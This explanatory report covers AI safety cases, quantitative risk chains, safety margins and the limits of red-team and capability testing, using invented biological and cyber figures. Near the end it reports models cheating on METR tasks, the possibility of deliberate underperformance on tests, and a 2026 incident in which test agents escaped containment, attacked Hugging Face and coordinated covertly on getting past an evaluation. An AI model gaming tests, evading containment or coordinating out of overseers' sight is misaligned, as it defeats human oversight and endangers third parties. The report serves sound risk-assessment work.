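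At the top of a safety case is a claim. For the invented model, it could be that the version on sale adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Below it are the narrower claims that support it:

- Few groups seriously attempt such an attack each year.
- The safeguards nearly always stop those groups from getting dangerous help.
- The help would rarely make the difference between failure and success.
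- No other route from the model to such an attack adds much to the risk.

Evidence supports the lowest claims. The evidence for the safeguards could be the records of a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. An argument then explains why the evidence is enough for the claim above it. The argument deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence. A critic may accept that the red team failed to get past the filters and still reject the claim, because the testers had two weeks and real attackers might have a year.

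Some AI safety researchers hope that safety cases will make risk models unnecessary. Touzet and colleagues disagree, because a safety case doesn't aim to work through every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. In the invented case, the fourth claim needs this evidence most, because it depends on how well people have searched for scenarios beyond the already identified one that the other three claims address.

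An argument also becomes less certain with each claim it depends on. If a case rests on ten independent claims, a developer that is 95% sure of each can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists this as a difficulty in quantifying safety cases, along with the often doubtful assumption that the claims are independent.

#### The model cannot do the harmful thing

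The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the skill that the harm requires. The developer can't test this directly, since that would mean letting someone build a weapon, so it chooses harmless tasks that are no harder than the crucial steps. If the model fails these tasks, it presumably can't manage those steps either. Goemans and colleagues published a template for such an argument in 2024, using cyber-attacks as the example.

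The inference depends on the tasks actually being easier and covering the right kind of help. If testers ask a model to break into a network alone and it fails, they have learned little about how much it speeds up professionals who do the difficult parts themselves. The developer also has to show that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model. Attackers may give it better tools, more attempts or additional training, and any of these could turn a failing score into a passing one. The model must also not have failed on purpose, which becomes a realistic worry once a model can recognise that it is being tested.

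An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or whether its filters work. If the tests included additional training, the argument can hold even after the model is stolen. But it holds only as long as the model keeps failing the tests. A model that passes the easier tasks may still be unable to do the harmful thing, but the developer no longer has a reason for saying so.

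#### Safeguards prevent the harmful use

A developer in that position usually makes a safeguard argument, conceding that the model could be dangerous but claiming that refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring prevent attackers from using the dangerous ability. This argument requires more premises, and most of them are about attackers who are trying to get past the safeguards.

| Premise | What would defeat it |
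|---|---|
| The safeguards cover every way of reaching the model | A partner's service runs without the filters, or someone steals the model |
| The red team was as skilled and persistent as real attackers | An outsider finds a method that the testers missed |
| An attacker cannot assemble dangerous help from harmless-looking answers | A group divides its project into innocent questions, or uses several models |
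| The developer closes new gaps before anyone exploits them | A method spreads privately for months before the developer notices |
| The tested version and the version on sale have the same protection | An update weakens a filter without anyone repeating the tests |

Developers can also misread their own test results. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests. A group that sends one request has a 2% chance of getting an answer. With 50 independent attempts, its chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account after the third one. But the safety case needs the chance that a determined group succeeds over its whole project, and the block rate per request is a poor substitute for that.

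Measuring effort is one way around this problem. In an example safety case from 2025, Clymer and colleagues propose that a red team record how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before investing that much, which is still a judgement because nobody can survey those people.

### The biological risk in three factors

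The invented developer can now state its case for the biological risk of 0.6 in 10,000. When it set its capability tier, it assumed 20 small groups per year. Here it uses a coarser description of the same threat and counts only the three groups that make a serious attempt. All the figures are again invented:

3 serious attempts per year × 0.02 chance that the safeguards fail × 0.001 chance that the model's help makes an attempt succeed that would otherwise have failed = 0.00006, or 0.6 in 10,000 per year.

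The second factor covers a group's whole project. The third excludes groups that would have succeeded anyway, so the result is a marginal risk. The product is the expected number of additional attacks per year rather than the probability of at least one, but the two are almost identical when the figures are this small.

Since the factors are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the risk, but some could be more wrong than others. The next table gives the value at which each factor would bring the risk up to the limit if the other two stayed the same. It also shows how the risk changes across an invented range of plausible values for each factor.

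| Factor | Assumed value | Value that reaches the limit | Plausible range | Risk per year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 3 | 5 | 1 to 10 | 0.2 to 2 in 10,000 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 15 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the help is decisive | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.06 to 6 in 10,000 |

This result depends on the safeguards. A successful group of outside hackers could raise the safeguards' chance of failure from 0.02 to 0.5 in an afternoon, and without any safeguards the risk would be 30 in 10,000, fifty times the estimate. The developer's case is therefore a safeguard argument, even if the developer also argues that the model has limited usefulness. To make an inability argument, the developer would have to show that the third factor is below about 0.00003, so that the risk would stay under the limit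 even without safeguards.

A risk can also be within the limit at the developer's best guess but exceed it once uncertainty is included. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in the figure of 0.02 but sees a 10% chance that somebody will publish a reliable way past the filters, which would raise the figure to 0.5. The average chance of failure is then 0.068, mostly because of the less likely case, and the risk is about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

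The factors can also change together. News of a reliable method would probably attract more groups and help each of them. With six attempts per year and a failure chance of 0.2, the risk would be 12 in 10,000, although neither change seems extraordinary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges a similar gap in its own approach, which doesn't account for more attackers trying when success becomes more likely.

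### What one laboratory trial can supply

The usefulness of the model's help is the easiest of the three factors to study by experiment. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

About 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. Chance could easily explain this difference. The group with language models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the other group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

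The trial is useful evidence about large effects. The invented developer set its capability tier at the point where six in ten novices could master the laboratory work. At that rate, about 46 people in the group with language models would have finished, but roughly four did. This is strong evidence that these models were still far below the tier for novices of this kind under these conditions.

The trial is much weaker evidence about small effects, and whether a risk meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 can depend on them. If an attack required three difficult steps and the models helped equally with each, the combined multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.4, which would mean that access to a model protects the public, to an alarming 18. A larger trial would narrow the range, but no affordable trial could directly measure a 1 in 1,000 chance that a group's success depends on the model.

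Such a trial doesn't measure some links in the chain, including how many groups want to carry out an attack, how often they get past a company's filters, and whether they can obtain materials without attracting attention. The participants were also volunteers doing legal work on a schedule, and a committed group might persist for longer. The models are now old, too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counts studies of this kind among the most comprehensive sources of evidence but notes that they apply to specific models and quickly become obsolete. A developer with a stronger model can't simply copy the figure of 1.4 into its own safety case.

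### Nine cyber-attacks in numbers

The most detailed public attempt to fill in whole chains concerns cyber-attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

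The researchers first estimated the damage from each scenario without AI. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment, they assumed ten criminal groups that each attack 200 times a year. With a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, this gives roughly $102 million per year. They then checked whether the figure made sense. It implied an income of perhaps $150,000 per criminal, which seemed believable, and it was compatible with an independent estimate of worldwide ransom payments.

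#### How the experts made their estimates

The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. The researchers used two sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench consists of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real security flaws. They asked experts to imagine a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that model.

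The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For every factor and level of difficulty, each specialist gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their figures. One scenario required 50 estimates from each person in each round, so the specialists covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses.

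For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply along the chain, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

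To combine the estimates, a computer drew a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. Using a single expert for each calculation preserved any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic across factors. The result was a range of possible average losses per year.

#### What they found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated damage, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, which suggests that a developer should watch for more frequent attacks as well as more skilful ones. The researchers had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the count of seven is weaker evidence than it seems.

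In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled attacker. Murray and colleagues also found that part of the apparent reduction came from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the most expensive possibilities and lowered the average.

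The simulated experts' results for ransomware against small businesses show how wide the uncertainty is:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million per year | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves even the hardest selected tasks | $30 million per year | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

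In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The ranges in the two rows overlap almost entirely, even though a large advance in AI separates them. Under a hypothetical regulatory limit of $500 million per year, both cases would meet the limit at the most likely value and exceed it at the high estimate. The human experts' ranges were even wider at the higher levels of ability.

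Some of the links between tests and harm are also weak. Neither set of tasks includes negotiation, so the researchers tied the chance of extracting a ransom to Cybench, partly because it contains cryptography problems. They explain this choice, and the main advantage of putting numbers on a risk at this stage is that anyone who disagrees can replace that one estimate and recalculate.

A developer could not yet base a safety case on these results, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates cover all attackers of a given type using AI of a given ability, so a developer would have to work out how much its own model contributes. The calculations also leave out improved defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get this access. In the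 biological chain, that factor is 0.02, and the whole result depends on it.

### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the way people write safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust whatever supports a conclusion one already favours, and it can affect even honest engineers.

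The standard example became a British military surveillance plane, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to address the danger of such a fire. An official inquiry concluded that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had been flying for more than 30 years.

AI developers face this pressure more strongly because they also earn the revenue from a release. Each of the three factors in the biological chain leaves room for a slightly favourable judgement. If the developer chose two attempts instead of three, 0.01 instead of 0.02 and 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the estimated risk would fall to a sixth of the original figure, and none of these choices would look dishonest by itself.

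Leveson is also concerned about hazards that nobody has identified. A safety case can organise known dangers well and still omit the most important one. Risk models have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods depend on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system might fail, which makes them poorly suited to models that work in open-ended settings. The selection of the nine cyber scenarios favoured attacks that were already common, so a new kind of attack was unlikely to be included.

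Leveson recommends starting by assuming that the system is unsafe and looking for ways it could cause harm. She developed system-theoretic process analysis to do this. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe the method as reasoning backwards from an undesired event to how controls might not work as intended, and they encourage AI companies to use it.

For the invented model, the undesired event could be a dangerous answer reaching a user, and the control is the filter. An analyst would ask how this could happen even if the filter worked as designed. An employee might have switched the filter off for a trusted research customer whose account someone later stole. The filter might check each message separately, while the danger lies in the whole conversation. A new voice feature might bypass the filter. A figure of 0.02 that came from attacking the text version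 of the product would not reflect any of these failures.

Defenders of safety cases have adopted much of this criticism. In newer versions of the method, writers list possible "defeaters" for every claim, facts that would make it false or break its connection to the claim above. They then record how they ruled each one out, or that they couldn't. Similarly, the Code already requires developers to state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

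A second remedy is to have somebody else look for faults. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a separate team prepare a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. That team gets credit for finding faults, such as the voice feature that bypasses the filter, whereas the people writing the safety case get credit when their argument holds together.

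Independent reviewers can fail too, so it makes sense to test them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test in which an expert reviewer received a cyber risk model with three of its twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, secretly falsified. He objected to all three. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and Murray and colleagues worry that experts who receive a finished model may stay too close to its figures. Still, a regulator could easily run the same check on the reviewers of an actual safety case.

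These remedies work better against bias than against unknown hazards. A hostile reviewer will notice a generous assumption, but may be no better than the developer at imagining a kind of attack that has never happened. Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access to the model, its safeguards and its test records. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend allowing an ample buffer in the assessed risk for unforeseen dangers. The hypothetical developer has left a margin of 0.4 in 10,000 for them, but that margin must also cover every error in its three factors.

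## How large must the safety margin be?

The invented developer estimates its biological risk at 0.6 in 10,000 per year, which is 0.4 in 10,000 below its limit. Whether that gap is large enough depends on how wrong the estimate could be. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the safety margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no size or method for calculating one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, repeats the Code's requirements without adding a number or formula. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often apply their thresholds without including a margin.

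### What the margin must cover

Measure 4.1 lists three sources of error. The sources of the risk can change after the assessment, for instance because the model becomes more capable. The assessment can be wrong if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and is more likely to be wrong if similar assessments have a poor record. And safeguards can fail when somebody gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

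All three can affect the biological chain, in which the developer multiplied 3 serious attempts per year by a 0.02 chance that the safeguards fail and a 0.001 chance that the model's help is decisive. Better tools for the model would raise the 0.001. Poor testing would mean that the true figure was higher than 0.001 all along. A new way to get past the filters would raise the 0.02.

The margin only has to last until the next assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The margin therefore mainly has to cover changes that the developer doesn't make itself or doesn't notice. A model that anyone can download needs a larger margin because the developer can't withdraw it.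 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes a margin as especially necessary for such releases.

### Three ways to express a margin

#### A factor on the estimate

The simplest margin is a fixed factor by which the developer multiplies its estimate before comparing it with the limit. Under US rules, for example, the structure of a large passenger aircraft must generally withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Toxicologists often divide the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.

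Engineers choose a larger safety factor when loads or materials are hard to predict, when a part would break without warning, or when its failure would kill people. They accept a smaller one when extra strength has a serious drawback, such as added weight in an aircraft. They also revise factors as they learn. In 1999, the main American code for pressure vessels lowered its factor on tensile strength from 4 to 3.5, after decades of improvement in materials and inspection.

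The next table applies two possible factors to the invented model, whose limit is 1 in 10,000 for each risk. All the figures are invented.

| Systemic risk | Estimate per year | With a factor of 1.5 | With a factor of 2 | Largest factor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 1.25 |
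| Loss of control | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.75 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.4 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 2.5 |

None of the four would pass with a safety factor of 3, which is modest for estimates that may be reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A safety factor suits a risk when the developer has a single estimate based largely on judgement. But the factor is also a judgement, because an aircraft company can test whether 1.5 is enough by loading a wing until it breaks, while an AI developer has no comparable test for a catastrophe.

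#### An upper confidence bound

A developer that has counted successes and failures can calculate the margin from them by replacing its best estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value high enough that the true one probably lies below it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a red team runs 150 separate projects against the safeguards and succeeds in three. The best estimate of the chance that the safeguards fail is 3 in 150, or 0.02. The 95% upper bound is about 0.05, which raises the biological risk to 1.5 in 10,000, well above the limit. The risk meets the limit when the bound is 0.033, and to bring it down that far the red team would need about 550 projects with the same success rate.

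If the red team had failed in all 150 projects, the upper bound would be about 0.02. So 0.02 could be either a best estimate with no margin or a cautious estimate that already includes one, and readers of the safety case need to know which.

Nuclear engineers often require 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They can show this by running a simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and finding that every run stays below the limit. If more than 5% of outcomes exceeded the limit, the chance of all 59 runs staying below it would be less than 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

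A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in a limited number of trials, but not for a red team that was less skilled than real attackers or a reactor simulation that omitted a way the reactor could fail. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound without correcting either problem.

#### A capability buffer

A developer that relies on capability tiers can instead build its margin into the tests, by setting an alert level below the tier and acting when a model reaches that level. The invented developer placed its biological tier at the point where six in ten novices can master the laboratory work. Suppose better tools and training could raise this success rate by 5 percentage points a month, and the developer repeats the test every four months. The rate could then rise by 20 points between tests, so the alert level should be four in ten. Errors in the test would be a reason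 to set the alert level even lower.

A buffer works best when ability rises gradually and the developer needs time to prepare safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a qualitative buffer, setting the limit at roughly the "substantial" level of harm to leave room before the "severe" level. Developers don't always explain how they size their buffers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25% for describing how it allows for later improvements to a model. The company mentioned a "safety buffer", but its framework did not specify which improvements or forecasts the buffer was meant to cover.

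### When the argument itself is wrong

Each of these margins assumes that the developer's overall argument is sound and only its inputs are uncertain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what happens without that assumption. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated its probability *given that the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability that matters is:

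P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and, if there is one, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second product is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a flaw in the report.

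For the invented biological risk, suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is flawed and a 1% chance per year of catastrophe if it is. The calculation is:

(0.00006 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0000594 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.00016, or 1.6 in 10,000.

The risk now exceeds the limit, and the possible flaw accounts for more of that risk than the developer's original estimate does. Better filters would not solve the problem, because even if they lowered the original estimate to zero, the flaw would still use up the whole limit of 1 in 10,000.

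The result depends heavily on the two new inputs, as the following table of invented figures shows.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If a flaw means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe | If it means 1% | If it means 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.7 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.7 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 |

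One objection is that a flaw could just as easily have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the estimate should raise the probability. This answer is weaker for an estimate of 0.6 in 10,000 than for one in a billion. A developer that made pessimistic guesses may well have overstated the risk, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be an average over mistakes in both directions.

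Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and reports deserved to be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise a hundredfold. The invented estimate would rise only to 0.7 in 10,000 with 10% trust in the correction, and would reach the limit at about 40% trust.

#### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, but records of similar work give some idea. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding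 and copying.

To make the guess less arbitrary, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In the biological case, the theory could be that a small group needs help with laboratory work more than with anything else. The model is the chain of three factors, which might omit a route to the harm, and the calculations might contain a spreadsheet error. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the product of three chances: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. With invented values of 98%, 95% and 99%, the product is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of a flaw. A developer that claims only a 1% chance of a flaw has to be more confident than this about every part.

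Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, used around 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a planet-destroying reaction was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

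That safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space, but if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would have been left to observe it. Two researchers noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Other mistakes have had worse consequences. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

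AI developers could build their own record, and they have reason to, because the Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that the margin must cover. A developer could count how many of its past assessments it later had to correct in a way that mattered. Even if none of 50 assessments had needed such a correction, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such errors was below about 6%.

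#### Estimating the harm if there is a flaw

The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is even harder to know. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it in the accelerator case. They instead ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and whether anyone has an argument for a number that low. For the invented model, with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below about 0.4% per year.

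An AI developer may be able to argue for a figure lower than the 1% in the example. In the biological chain, the risk without any safeguards is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3% per year. If the only possible flaw were a complete failure of the safeguards, 1% would be too pessimistic, and the total would be about 0.9 in 10,000, just inside the limit. To defend the 1%, a critic would have to argue that the chain might also be wrong about the number of attempts or the usefulness of the model's help, or that it omits a worse scenario. This dispute is more productive than one about flaws in general because each side can point to evidence.

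The developer can also reduce the chance that a flaw matters by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this. Its arguments were that such black holes would decay, that any which didn't decay would be harmless for another reason, and that the survival of certain stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases. The invented developer could add an argument about controls on the materials an attacker needs. If each of its two arguments had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in 1 case in 10,000, which would add only 0.01 in 10,000 to the risk. But two arguments by the same team, using the same tests, are unlikely to be independent.

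Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, as some readers worried it would. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. A frontier developer can't make this argument about a risk whose mechanism it has described in its own threat scenario.

### How large the errors have been

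#### Capability gained after the assessment

A model can become more dangerous without being changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that this is a particular concern with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users can often improve these models' results by giving them more computing power. Repeated attempts also help. If a model completes a difficult step in 10% of attempts, someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a correct result will succeed 88% of the time. A test that allowed only one attempt would understate that person's chance of success almost ninefold.

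#### Tests that miss what a model can do

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that tests can miss that a model has reached a capability threshold if testers don't draw out enough of its ability. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires developers to be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers at getting the most out of a model. Ziosi and colleagues also cite research showing that testers who can see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than testers with deeper access.

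A measurement from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. METR (2026) tried to determine the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
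|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tests |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as robust. A longer time horizon doesn't increase every risk in proportion, so estimates of harm aren't necessarily wrong by the same factor. But a developer that set a tier at 40 hours, for example, could report that the model was safely below it or far above it, depending on the scoring rule. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities, much as Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments.

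The tests were also near the limit of what they could measure. Of METR's 228 tasks, only five were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 45% on such tasks, at 95% confidence. An inability argument based on these five tasks would be very weak, and the developer would need harder tests before it could choose a sensible buffer.

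Cheating shows that a model may look for a way to score well instead of doing the task. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could also deliberately perform badly. A safety factor based on ordinary measurement error doesn't allow for this, because repeating the test would produce the same misleading result. The Code asks developers to minimise such deception by using state-of-the-art techniques. If a developer can't rule it out, any margin that relies on the model failing tests has a weak basis.

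#### Safeguards that fail

On safeguards, Ziosi and colleagues report a public competition in which participants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also conclude that red teams regularly miss failures before release. The number of successful attacks isn't a failure rate, and many of them may have produced nothing useful to a terrorist. Still, so many successes make it hard to defend a safety case that assumes a filter will work as well against everyone as it did against the developer's own testers.

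### The Hugging Face incident

Developers also rely on containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its existing safeguards failed. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release.

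The incident was also far larger than people first believed. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the attack was first attributed to one or two agents, copies of a model working on their own, but METR's investigation found roughly 700. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. They evidently treated it as a test, so it is risky to assume that models behave the same way in evaluations as they do elsewhere.

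A single incident should raise the estimate of a developer that had thought containment failure very unlikely, though it can't establish how often containment fails. In an invented example, a developer might think there is a 90% chance that its containment has a 1% risk of failing each year and a 10% chance that the risk is 20%, which averages to about 3%. If its own containment then failed within a year, the 20% figure would become the more likely one, and the average would rise to about 14%. A failure at another company is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how similar the two companies' barriers are.

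The margin should also cover testing, a stage that developers can easily overlook. In this incident, the testing itself exposed another company to harm, and a margin calculated only for the version on sale would not have covered that risk.

### Can caution make every model unacceptable?

A developer that took all this evidence seriously might choose a pessimistic value for every input, but the safety margins would then multiply. If the invented developer doubled each of its three biological factors, the estimated risk would rise eightfold, to 4.8 in 10,000. Doubling every factor in a chain of ten would raise the estimate about a thousandfold. Almost any model would fail, however good its safeguards, and the developer could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

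The arithmetic supports this objection when the errors are independent. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that each factor is no more than double its best guess. The chance that all three are more than double is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000, so the figure of 4.8 in 10,000 is far more cautious than any of its inputs. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the best guess, the 95% bound for the product is about 3.3 times its best guess, or 2 in 10,000. For ten factors, it would be about nine times the best guess.

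The remedy is to use best guesses and honest ranges at every step of the chain and add a margin once, to the final estimate. The AI Office could then see how much caution the developer had applied, instead of searching for it in a dozen assumptions. The developer would also see more accurately which factor matters most, which it needs to know when deciding where to spend money on safeguards.

This works only if the ranges reflect how the factors move together. If all three always rose at once, the eightfold increase would be the right bound. No range can allow for a scenario that the chain omits. For this reason, Ord and colleagues argue that conservative inputs are not enough, and that an estimate must also be robust to errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. The single margin must therefore include the chance that the argument is flawed, which the developer can add at the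 end, as in the earlier calculation.

Setting the margin once makes the test fairer, but the invented biological risk, at 2 in 10,000, still exceeds its limit. For its present estimate to pass, the developer would have to know each factor to within about a third, instead of a factor of two. Alternatively, it could halve the chance that its safeguards fail, from 0.02 to 0.01, which would bring the upper bound just under the limit before any allowance for a flawed argument. If it can do neither, it may argue openly for a higher limit, but it can't make the model acceptable by choosing a smaller margin.

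## Can every risk be acceptable while the total is not?

Suppose the invented developer has strengthened its safeguards and evidence enough that its four original figures are final and include every allowance for error. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.6 in 10,000 for biological harm, 0.8 in 10,000 for cyber offence, 0.5 in 10,000 for loss of control and 0.4 in 10,000 for harmful manipulation. All four figures are below the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000, but they add up to 2.3 in 10,000.

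Anyone who would refuse a risk of 2.3 in 10,000 from a single product must therefore reject this model, even though it passes every individual test. The developer needs to know what the sum measures before deciding which limit should apply to the total, because a sum of probabilities isn't always the probability that at least one of the harms occurs.

### Bounds on the total

The chance that at least one of the four catastrophes happens in a given year has a lower and an upper bound, however the risks are related. It can't be smaller than the largest single figure, 0.8 in 10,000, because any year with a cyber catastrophe is a year with at least one catastrophe. It can't be larger than the sum, because the sum counts every bad year at least once, and counts a year with several catastrophes several times. If p₁ to p₄ are the four probabilities:

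largest of p₁ to p₄ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

The total reaches the upper bound if no two catastrophes happen in the same year. It reaches the lower bound if the other three happen only in years with a cyber catastrophe. If the four risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.99994 × 0.99992 × 0.99995 × 0.99996), which is 2.2998 in 10,000 and practically equal to the sum. Adding works this well only because the risks are small. Four independent risks of 30% each would add up to 120%, but the chance of at least one happening would be 76%.

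| How the four invented risks are related | At least one catastrophe in a year | Two or more in a year | Expected catastrophes per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 2.3 in 10,000 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Independent | 2.2998 in 10,000 | 0.0002 in 10,000 | 2.3 |
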